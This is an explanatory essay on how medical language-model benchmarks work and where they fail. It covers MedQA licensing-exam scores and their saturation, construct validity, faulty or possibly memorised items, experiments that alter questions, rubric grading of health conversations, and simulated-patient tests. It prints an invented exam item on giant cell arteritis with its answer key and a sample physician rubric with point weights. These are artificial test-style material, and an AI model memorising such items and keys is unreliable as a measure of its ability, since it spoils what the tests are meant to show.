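# From medical licensing-exam benchmarks to rubric-based evaluation of health conversations

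## What an exam question and a health conversation ask of a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce fitting replies to what people type. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. To measure how well a model does a task, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method that they can apply to one model after another. The best-known medical benchmarks took their problems from licensing exams, the tests a doctor must pass to practise (in the United States, the USMLE). Since 2025, developers have increasingly used another design, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, in which the model replies in its own words to a health conversation and a grader checks the reply against criteria written by physicians.

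More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), up from 230 million in January, a figure given in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Only OpenAI can count these users, and its category includes insurance paperwork and exercise plans as well as chest pain. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), an independent Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful, though people without medical training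 often cannot tell whether an answer that seems helpful is correct.

### One illness in two forms

Giant cell arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries, chiefly those of the head. It affects people over 50 and can cause sudden, permanent blindness if nobody treats it. An exam question about it might run as follows (the case is invented, as is the message after it):

> A 74-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of a three-week history of headache over the right temple. Her jaw aches when she chews and recovers when she stops. Yesterday the vision in her right eye went dark for five minutes. Her scalp is tender over the right temple and the artery there feels thickened. Her erythrocyte sedimentation rate is 88 mm/h. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
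>
> A. Carbamazepine
> B. Referral to a dentist
> C. High-dose glucocorticoids today
> D. Sumatriptan
> E. Biopsy of the temporal artery, with treatment only if the result is positive

The answer is C. The sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, is high at 88. E is tempting but wrong, because the patient's sight is in danger and steroid treatment should not wait for the biopsy.

Now suppose that the same woman has a son, and that he types this into a chatbot:

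> my mums had headaches for a few weeks and now her jaw hurts when she eats. dentist couldnt find anything. she hates going to the doctor. is it ok if she just keeps taking ibuprofen or is there something better

Answering the exam question requires recognising a pattern and knowing which step comes first. That is real medical knowledge, and a model without it would fail the son too. But item writers have already put every fact the answer depends on into the case, left out untypical details that might confuse a good candidate, and phrased the question so that someone who knows the subject could answer it with the options covered. They do this to be fair and to make one option clearly the best.

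The son has done none of that work. He does not give his mother's age, which largely determines how worrying her symptoms are. At 74, a new headache with jaw pain on chewing is alarming, while at 40 giant cell arteritis is very unlikely and a strained jaw joint is far more probable. He does not mention her eyes, because he has no reason to connect them with her jaw. The model must therefore identify what is missing without any cue in the message, then choose its follow-up questions. A doctor in a clinic might ask this patient thirty questions, but the son would probably stop answering a chatbot by the fifth. Only two or three of them (her age, any change in vision, a tender scalp) would change the advice.

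The reply also can't consist of questions alone, since he may never write back. A good reply therefore gives conditional advice about urgency. If she is over 50, a doctor should see her today, and if her sight has dimmed or gone even for a moment, she should go to an emergency department now. The reply should also reflect how little anyone can know from three lines of text. It should explain that most causes of these symptoms are harmless, but one threatens her sight and a doctor can check for it quickly. "Your mother has giant cell arteritis" would be too certain, while "Headaches can have many causes" would be true but useless to him.

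The reply can leave out biopsies, sedimentation rates and the other causes of headache for now, but it has to address the ibuprofen, because he asked about it and because the pills may dull the pain while the danger to her eyes remains. He also needs to be able to act on the reply. His mother hates going to the doctor, so "consult a healthcare professional" will achieve little, but one sentence that he can read out to her, or to the receptionist at the surgery, might get her there.

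Developers now describe much of this as skills to work on. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists, among the gains of a new model, recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context, explaining uncertainty and making complex information easier to understand. The usual exam gives no marks for any of these skills. Unlike exam answers, they also conflict with each other, because each further question delays the warning and each further caution makes the important one harder to find. Two competent physicians could write quite different replies to the son, both good, and no answer key could list every good reply.

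### Saturation and construct validity

If every student in a university mathematics class scores between 98 and 100 on a test of single-digit sums, the test cannot show who is the best mathematician. A benchmark with this problem is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest score any model has reached on the test.

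They also calculate a saturation index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance alone. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which lies between 0 and 1. On a 1,000-question exam where the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%, the index is about 0.88, which falls in the band they label high. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would be about 0.02.

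The result depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the error. They first replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. With all 1,000 questions counted, the same two-point gap would give an index of about 0.01, and the exam would seem to separate the models well. When they left out the square root, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same band. Their count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore best read as "many". More important for medicine, benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with closed formats such as multiple choice, so moving from exam options to free text does not by itself give lasting protection against saturation.

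Saturation is not necessarily bad news, because near-perfect scores on a sound test mean that models can do the task. This interpretation depends on whether the test measures what people take it to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

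Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they use questionnaires such as the Beck Depression Inventory of 1961. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that such a questionnaire might predict some outcomes of depression well but still be a poor measure of it, if most of its items concerned sleep and appetite and few concerned low mood. One way to check whether a questionnaire measures depression is to compare people's scores with a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

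Alaa and colleagues applied that check to MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing exams. They matched each question with ten real cases, using doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the plan for the patient included the drug or diagnosis that answered the question. They then tested several models on both. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. On the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored 29%, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the matching cases. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54%) but higher on the real cases (48%).

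These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, and the team concedes that two cases with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. The notes were also far more cluttered than the exam cases, which contain only what the answer requires. Still, the experiment shows how to test a benchmark's validity instead of assuming it. It does not show how a model would handle the son's message, because the doctor who wrote a hospital note had already asked the questions.

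Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Alaa and colleagues point out a further difficulty with licensing exams. Decades of adjustment to how humans perform have made these exams a proxy for a human candidate's readiness to practise, but nobody has shown that they are the same proxy for a model. A young doctor who passes has also spent years talking to patients, while a model may pass without ever having had to ask a patient for basic information.

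### How to grade a reply in free text

A program can mark an exam question by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. Exact matching of this sort was the most common scoring method in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, with 81% using it at least in part and 41% using nothing else. It cannot grade a reply to the son, so evaluators use a few other methods.

The simplest way to grade a reply is to have a clinician read it and give it an overall rating, say from 1 to 5. This uses all of the clinician's judgement, including about things nobody thought to write down in advance. But a developer cannot tell from a 3 alone whether the reply was accurate but cold, or kind but slightly wrong.

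Alternatively, the clinician sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Many people find comparing easier than rating, and the choice directly shows which of the two models did better on that message. But it doesn't show how good either reply is, because the clinician picks one even if both tell the son that ibuprofen is fine and say nothing more.

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. It is a list of criteria for one reply, each a statement that a grader marks as met or not met, and each worth a positive or negative number of points. For the son's message a physician might write:

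| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that loss of vision, even brief, needs emergency care at once | +10 |
| Says that a doctor should see her the same day if she is over 50 | +8 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as changes in vision or a tender scalp | +5 |
| Answers the question about ibuprofen | +3 |
| States as a fact that she has giant cell arteritis | −5 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain passes | −9 |

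A reply that gives both warnings and deals with the ibuprofen, but asks no questions, scores 21 of a possible 26 points. One that asks about her symptoms, approves the ibuprofen and suggests waiting a week scores −1. The developer can see where each reply went wrong, which an overall rating would have hidden. The weights are opinions, though, and another physician might well give more points to the question about symptoms than to the same-day appointment. The rubric also covers only what its writer foresaw, so a reply that told the son to double his mother's dose of ibuprofen would lose no points.

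Either a person or a machine can apply the criteria. Physicians' time is expensive, and a benchmark with thousands of conversations requires a great many grading decisions for each new model. Developers therefore often use a model grader, a second language model that receives the conversation, the reply and a criterion, and outputs whether the reply meets it. In the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, grading by a model (17% at least in part) was already somewhat more common than rating by humans (13%). The drawback is that the score then depends on the grader as well as the model being tested.

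Benchmarks influence how models are developed as well as measuring them. Bean and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which improvements to a model count as useful. A team with two candidate versions of a chatbot will tend to release the one with the higher score. If the score is exam accuracy, a version that knows slightly more pharmacology beats one that would have asked about the mother's eyes. The version that asks will win if the score comes from rubrics that reward questions, perhaps even on messages where it didn't need to ask.

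OpenAI says it uses dedicated training to improve the models that handle health conversations, and that it turns physicians' comments on more than 700,000 sample replies into rubrics its researchers use to measure progress. The company therefore builds the product, commissions the standard and announces the result. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* noted that no independent third party had verified the claims made in June 2026. A developer can also use a model grader's verdicts as the reward in training, which teaches the model to produce whatever the grader marks as meeting the rubric. A mistake in the rubric then affects how the chatbot answers as well as how it is scored.

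## Licensing-exam scores and their rise to the ceiling

The questions in MedQA come from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. A "MedQA score" now usually refers to the English part, which follows the USMLE.

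Jin and colleagues wanted to give researchers in question answering a harder problem. As they explain in the journal version of *What Disease Does This Patient Have?*, exams suited this purpose because examiners write them to test a doctor's professional ability, so many questions need several steps of reasoning. Only about 2% of the English questions ask for a single fact, according to Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Most of the others describe a patient, like the question about the 74-year-old with the aching jaw. Jin and colleagues' own system searched medical textbooks for relevant passages, which a second program used to pick an option. Researchers later began to interpret higher scores as greater medical ability, a habit that Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, trace through several years of papers.

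Of the English questions, 10,178 are for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The score is the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. The questions come in five-option and four-option versions. Random guessing would score 20% on the first and 25% on the second, so their results are not directly comparable. The 2026 results discussed here all come from the four-option version.

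### From 37% to 97%

| Year | System | Test questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Textbook search with a reading program | 36.7% |
| 2022 | Best model fine-tuned for the task | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna (tied) | 94.7% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% |

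For comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal give 60% as the human passing score and 87% as the score of a human expert.

The largest jumps came in 2022 and 2023. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM beat the previous best score by 17 points, although clinicians who read its free-text answers found gaps that the score had not revealed. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, gained another 19 points within months, as reported in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, then showed that GPT-4, a general model, could outperform specially tuned ones. It scored above 90% with Medprompt, a way of wording and repeating the request. *Capabilities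 of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google's Med-Gemini scored less than a point higher than that.

Test conditions differed between these systems. Flan-PaLM produced several answers to each question and submitted the most common one. Medprompt gave GPT-4 similar questions from the training set as worked examples, and asked each test question several times with the options in a different order. Med-Gemini could search the web when its answer was uncertain. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 configurations of current language models in October 2026, without search or worked examples. GPT-6.1 Sol, on its low reasoning setting, still answered 1,233 of the 1,273 questions correctly.

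How an evaluator runs a model can affect its score more than which leading model it is. On the same 1,273 questions, Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 Meta model, scored 89.9% when Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it and 83.8% when Freyer and colleagues did. This is most likely because the first team had it reason in writing before answering, while the second asked for only a letter. In the October tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 94.5% with reasoning on and 85.0% with it off. GLM-5 often failed to return a usable answer on its first attempt. It scored 89.7% with those failures counted as mistakes and 95.0% after the team let it try again.

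The 2025 models in the September tests were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The larger ones scored between 89% and 92%. By October 2026, 11 of the 15 configurations that Freyer and colleagues ran scored above 94%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, a paper from July 2026, describes MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to distinguish between current systems.

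### How much a one-point lead is worth

Suppose that a model answers 95% of the 1,273 test questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of all the similar ones that examiners could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error of the score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, about 1.2 points (roughly 15 questions) on either side of the score. The model's accuracy on the whole pool of possible questions could plausibly be anywhere from 93.8% to 96.2%.

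GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 questions correctly in the October tests, one more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its interval runs from 95.8% to 97.7% and overlaps those of the next six configurations, down to GLM-5 at 95.0%. The four leading models in September also had overlapping intervals.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. Both models answered the same questions, so a fairer test looks only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Freyer and colleagues did this for two models that return only a choice and a probability for each option. Of these questions, one model got 60 right and the other got 70 right. If each of those 130 questions were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about four times in ten.

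They also compared each of three models at a lower and a higher setting for how long the model reasons. The higher setting raised one score by 1.3 points and another by 1.0, and lowered the third by 0.9. None of these changes was statistically significant after they corrected for making three comparisons. A one-point lead therefore deserves little weight even under the sharper test, though a three-point lead is probably real.

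More than half of the test no longer helps to rank models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, all twelve models answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly, including a small Llama model from 2024 that scored only 67.5% overall. All twelve got another 12 questions wrong. At least two models differed on each of the remaining 593, but many of these questions only separate the weak models from the strong ones. The best model of October got 40 questions wrong, so its rank depends on a few dozen items.

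A model can score near 100% on MedQA and still lack much medical knowledge. MedXpertQA is a harder multiple-choice set that covers 17 specialties and gives about ten options per question. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged about 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. The newest models they tested date from January 2026, and current ones may well do better, but the gap between the two sets shows how much medical knowledge the licensing exam doesn't cover. Two models could both score 96% on MedQA and differ greatly in what they know about rare diseases.

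### Faulty questions

The practical ceiling should also be lower than 100%. A practising physician who reviewed samples of MedQA for Warner and colleagues found questions that nobody could answer as written. One asks what else a 23-year-old woman is likely to have, given a photograph of her nails, but the dataset contains no photograph. Another refers to a summary of a study that is missing. A third describes a man with chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55, and asks for the next step based on an ECG that is also missing. Warner and colleagues do not estimate how common such faults are.

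Saab and colleagues, the team behind Med-Gemini, had physicians re-examine the test questions and judged 7.4% unfit for use because essential information was missing, the answer key was wrong or more than one answer was defensible. That is about 94 of the 1,273 questions, which leaves about 1,179 sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 correctly. Even if it got every sound question right, it must also have matched the key on at least 54 of the 94 faulty ones. Guessing among four options would match about 24.

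The October results contain a similar oddity. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that mention a picture or an examination result that may be missing. Excluding them raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score only from 96.86% to 96.91%. The model therefore chose the keyed answer on 104 of the 108, close to its usual rate.

One innocent explanation for this is that the missing pictures were often unnecessary, which Freyer and colleagues did not check. The man with chest pain has a fast, irregular pulse and dangerously low blood pressure, which is enough to suggest that he needs an electric shock to restore his heart rhythm, whatever the ECG shows. The physician was right that the question is defective, but a candidate who is good at exams would probably still answer it correctly. A less innocent explanation is that a model may have already seen the question and its answer, which would produce the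 same score.

At the other extreme, Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions in MedQA and three other exam-style sets on which all twelve models were marked wrong. Only 12 of these questions are from MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the keyed one. The key could be wrong, or models trained on much the same web pages could share a mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to examine the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician checked those judgments, so they justify little more than a review of the keys.

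### Questions the models may have seen

MedQA has been public since 2020, and copies of its questions and answers are widespread online. Developers of closed models do not disclose their training text, so outsiders cannot look up whether it included the test questions. If it did, memorized answers could account for some of the 97% score.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only a question's four answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. On questions pooled from MedQA and two other sets, the best two models succeeded about 26% of the time and the weakest 9%. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not.

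Success at this task does not prove that a model memorized the question. Given "high-dose glucocorticoids today", "biopsy of the temporal artery" and "sumatriptan", a well-informed reader would guess that the question concerned an older person with a headache and possible giant cell arteritis, even if the question were new. The successful reconstructions were loose. On average, they contained less than a fifth of the words in the original, with rarer words counting for more. Questions that are easy to guess from their options may also be easier to answer, which would explain some of the difference between 88.4% and 81.0%.

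Every model failed to reconstruct at least 73% of the questions and still scored close to its overall accuracy on the ones it could not reconstruct, which is evidence against memory as the main explanation. The researchers conclude that familiarity contributes slightly. That seems fair, but the test can miss remembered answers because it requires a model to reconstruct the question from the options, while the exam requires it to answer a question it is given. A student may similarly recognise an old exam question and know that the answer was C without being able to recite the question.

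MedBullets, a newer set of questions, allows a rough comparison with MedQA. It contains USMLE-style cases from an exam-preparation question bank, public since April 2022. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA, and the best reached 89.1%. The gap could equally be due to harder questions or less familiar ones. Researchers have also tested models on altered versions of the exam questions, which shows more directly how much a score depends on the original wording and format.

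### The case for exams

Despite these faults, MedQA has advantages that are hard to match with a benchmark of free-text replies. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the entire test cost Freyer and colleagues about $1.10. Nobody has to judge the answers, so the scores don't depend on physicians who may disagree or on a second model with its own biases. The marking program can still make errors, and Warner and colleagues had to rewrite theirs because it rejected some correct answers that models had written in an unexpected form. Because the questions have not changed since 2020, anyone can also compare a current model with one from six years ago, provided they run both the same way.

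The exam is still useful for comparing models that score below the top. A hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside company may need a small model that runs on its own computers, and the six smaller models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored anywhere from 67.5% to 94.0%. A low score is also easier to interpret than a high one. A model that misses a third of the questions when given all the relevant facts and four answers to choose from is unlikely to be a safe source of medical advice.

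The best argument for licensing exams comes from a study of doctors. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) compared patient deaths with doctors' scores on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE. It covered 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, all under doctors who had trained abroad. After adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each additional point was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death, and 20 points, roughly one standard deviation, with a 4% lower risk. These reductions are relative, so if 10% of one doctor's patients died, about 9.6% would die under a doctor who scored 20 points higher.

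The study is observational, and higher scorers may differ in ways that statistical adjustment misses. Still, it provides the kind of evidence that construct validity requires, because it links scores to patient outcomes. If a multiple-choice test can predict deaths from heart failure, it measures at least something that matters in a doctor.

An exam score need not measure the same thing in a model as in a doctor. All the doctors in the study had attended medical school and treated patients under supervision, so the study cannot show what a score indicates without that background. In people, a high score probably also goes with diligence and careful reading, which help in practice as well as in exams. A model can obtain its score from text alone, without necessarily having those other qualities. In the experiment by Alaa and colleagues, GPT-4 was hardly more likely to get a hospital case right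 when it had answered a matching exam question correctly, which suggests that a model's high score may not come with them.

Even if the link did hold for models, the leading models' scores are too close together to predict which of them will give better advice. Norcini and colleagues could find a relationship because the doctors they studied had widely varying scores. The leading models are all within two or three points of each other, and much of that difference is noise.

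To establish the link, researchers would have to compare how well models with clearly different exam scores handle real patients, or at least real patients' cases. For years such work was rare. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in *JAMA*, examined 519 studies and found that only 5% used data from the care of real patients, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions. Even 5% is a generous count of the studies relevant to chatbots, because data from patient care can be a doctor's notes as well as anything a patient wrote. The review covers studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, when the best MedQA score rose from about 50% to 90%.

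## Experiments that alter the exam questions

Anyone can rewrite an exam question, whereas real patient records are hard to get. A model that knows the medicine behind an answer should still get it right when the question changes form. Researchers have tested this by removing the correct option, removing all the options, and turning the case into a conversation in which the model has to ask for the facts.

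### Taking away the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then judged the new option correct for 68 questions, and these became the test. In the question about the 74-year-old woman, the change would remove the glucocorticoids and leave four wrong options, so "None of the other answers" would be correct. The most tempting wrong option would be the biopsy.

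Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, reasoning in writing before they chose.

| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

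(The article's running text attributes the three middle falls to different models than its table does. The table also gives the counts of correct answers, so it is probably the reliable one.)

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the original questions correctly. On the altered questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got 40.

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score, and a drop suggests that it matches familiar patterns instead. A candidate who works out that the woman needs steroids today will not find them among the options and will choose "none". A candidate who has learned that headache, jaw pain and a tender scalp go with the words "temporal artery" will choose the biopsy. Both would probably have got the original question right. The scores of the two models built to reason at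 length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least, which fits this explanation.

Some of the fall could have a less damning explanation. The original question requires choosing the most appropriate of five steps, while the altered one requires judging whether any remaining step is good enough, with no standard for deciding. A careful doctor might pick the biopsy because the woman does need one. A model trained on thousands of exam questions may also have learned that "none" is seldom the answer. No doctors took the altered questions, so nobody knows how many points a competent person would lose. The sample is also small, so each question is worth 1.5 points.

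*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) helps to separate these explanations by testing models outside medicine, on questions in mathematics and other subjects that have no valid option. GPT-4.1 mini still chose an invalid option 31% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 14% of the time. The tendency to choose an option when none is valid is therefore partly general to language models, and it is weaker in newer ones.

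*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) provides evidence that models use familiar sets of options. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of image-based medical questions correctly without seeing the images, whereas guessing among five options would give 20%. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should have made the correct one easier to spot, if anything. Accuracy fell to 20%. When GPT-5 could see the images, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. So without the images, its advantage over guessing had apparently come from the wrong options that originally accompanied the correct one.

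*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) is the closest repeat of the "none" experiment on 2026 models. On 100 MedQA questions with the option "None of the other answers is correct", GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option 12% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6%. In the 2025 experiment, error rates on the altered questions ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 57% for Llama 3.3, so the problem has shrunk a good deal.

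It is harder to say how much of this is real progress. Afrasyab's instructions made the new models look better by telling them that one option might say the answer was not listed, and he describes the result as close to a best case for that reason. But his program also marked "none" as the only correct choice on all 100 questions, whereas the clinician in the earlier experiment had accepted it on only 68 of 100. The lack of such a filter makes the new models look worse, since some of the choices counted as errors in 2026 may have been defensible.

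Current models remain easy to mislead in other ways. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false information to medical questions. One type, false statements presented as authoritative or as rules, misled GPT-5.4 in 36% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly and made Gemini slightly worse.

### Taking away all the options

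The son who wrote to a chatbot about his mother's headaches gave it no answer options. To measure how much the options help, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions in MedQA and two similar sets, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each free-text answer with the answer key. The average accuracy of the twelve models they tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate without options, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. The drop was still present when they ran these models in September 2026.

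Lucky guesses can explain part of the 31-point difference. If a model knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options, it would score about 63% on the multiple-choice version, a gain of about 12 points. The other 19 points must come from something else, such as recognising an answer that the model could not have produced unaided, or ruling out the wrong ones.

Some of the drop in scores must also come from the questions. "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?" may have one best answer among four options but several good ones in a clinic, and the grader accepts only answers that match the key. An independent expert agreed with the grader on 49 of 50 verdicts, which shows that the grader compared answers with the key accurately, but not that the key was the only good answer.

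In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison with doctors for skin diseases. Dermatologists diagnosed 86% of their cases correctly with four answer options and 87% without. On a larger set covering 12 specialties, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% with the options to 48.6% without them. The two sets differ, and the dermatologists thought many of the skin cases needed a photograph to be diagnosed with certainty. Even so, removing the options did not lower the dermatologists' accuracy, which makes it hard to blame the models' fall mainly on unfair questions.

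The options also raise some models' scores more than others'. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, two MedGemma models, which Google had trained specifically for medicine, lost the most when the options were removed (40.0 and 37.6 points). Larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without. A hospital that chose a small model by its exam score would therefore underestimate how much worse it performs than a larger one.

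### Turning the case into a conversation

Even without answer options, the model still receives every fact that the item writer thought necessary. A model can know that a 74-year-old with jaw pain and a brief loss of vision needs steroids that day, yet fail to find out about the vision loss when she comes in about a headache.

Johri and colleagues built a test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One language model plays the patient, using the full case to answer questions in everyday language. The model under test plays the doctor and asks questions until it is ready to give a diagnosis, which a third model checks against the answer key. With answer options provided, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each scored 19 points lower in conversation than on the written cases. Mistral 7B scored 21 points lower, and LLaMA-2 7B, which had scored only 39.5% on the written cases, dropped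 8 points.

The team also gave the models two intermediate forms, which can show where the information is lost. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct with options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient's first description of the symptoms | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| The whole conversation, including answers to its questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The same conversation rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
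| The original written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |

When answer options were given, GPT-4 scored 10.7 points higher if it asked its own questions. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph added another 4.2 points without adding any facts, so GPT-4 had some trouble combining details scattered over several replies. Its score with the paragraph was still 15.1 points lower than with the original case, presumably mostly because some facts never came up in the conversation. Without answer options, this gap was 21.4 points, and rewriting the conversation made almost no difference.

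A fact may not come up because the model doesn't ask about it. Dermatologists who read 180 of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, and Mistral in 9%. The model may also stop too early. Only 53% of GPT-4's conversations ended at a point where an expert could name a single most likely diagnosis.

Other losses come from flaws in the test. The instructions told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but did not mention examinations or blood tests. The woman with the headache could describe her aching jaw but probably would not know her sedimentation rate. When the model asked about something not in the case, the simulated patient sometimes said the information was unavailable and sometimes denied having the symptom. Such a denial can steer a good doctor away from the right diagnosis,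 and Johri and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the models look worse than they are.

Later designs give the test results to someone else. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* adds a second simulated source for objective findings, and Oh, Park and Kim (2025), in *AutoMedic*, do much the same for general medicine. Their program first discards exam questions that do not concern a particular patient (fewer than 10% in MedQA), then divides the facts of each case. For the woman with the headache it would work roughly like this:

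1. The model playing the doctor learns only that she is a woman of 74.
2. The simulated patient knows about the headache, the jaw and the moment of darkness in her right eye.
3. A simulated member of staff holds the examination findings and the sedimentation rate, and releases each only on request.
4. After at most 20 exchanges, the doctor sees the exam question with its options and has to answer from what it has learned.

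Oh and colleagues tested nine models on six sets of questions, and on every set, every model was less accurate in conversation than on the written questions. They scored each model by squaring its conversational accuracy and dividing by its written accuracy. On one set of USMLE-style questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.47 and Llama 3 scored 0.29. A model that answered 80% of the written questions correctly would need about 61% accuracy in conversation to score 0.47.

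The fourth step makes the task harder than it would be in a clinic. In the written version, a model knows from the start whether the question is about the next test, the best drug or the diagnosis. In *AutoMedic* it finds out only after it can no longer ask anything, so it may have collected the facts for a sound diagnosis and lack the one allergy that decides between two drugs. (A thorough doctor would have asked about allergies anyway, but the loss still says little about diagnostic skill.)

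Some failures were in following instructions, not in medicine. The model playing the doctor had to mark each question with a tag that sent it to the patient or to the staff. Med42, a model tuned on medical text, invented the patient's replies instead of waiting for them. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 broke off conversations inappropriately. These are serious faults in a chatbot, but a different layout might have avoided them.

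### What exam scores predict about conversations

Models that do well on the written questions still tend to do better in conversation. In CRAFT-MD, the four models ranked in the same order on the written cases and in the conversations when they had answer options. Oh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between written and conversational accuracy, which means that differences in written accuracy account for a little over half of the variation in conversational accuracy.

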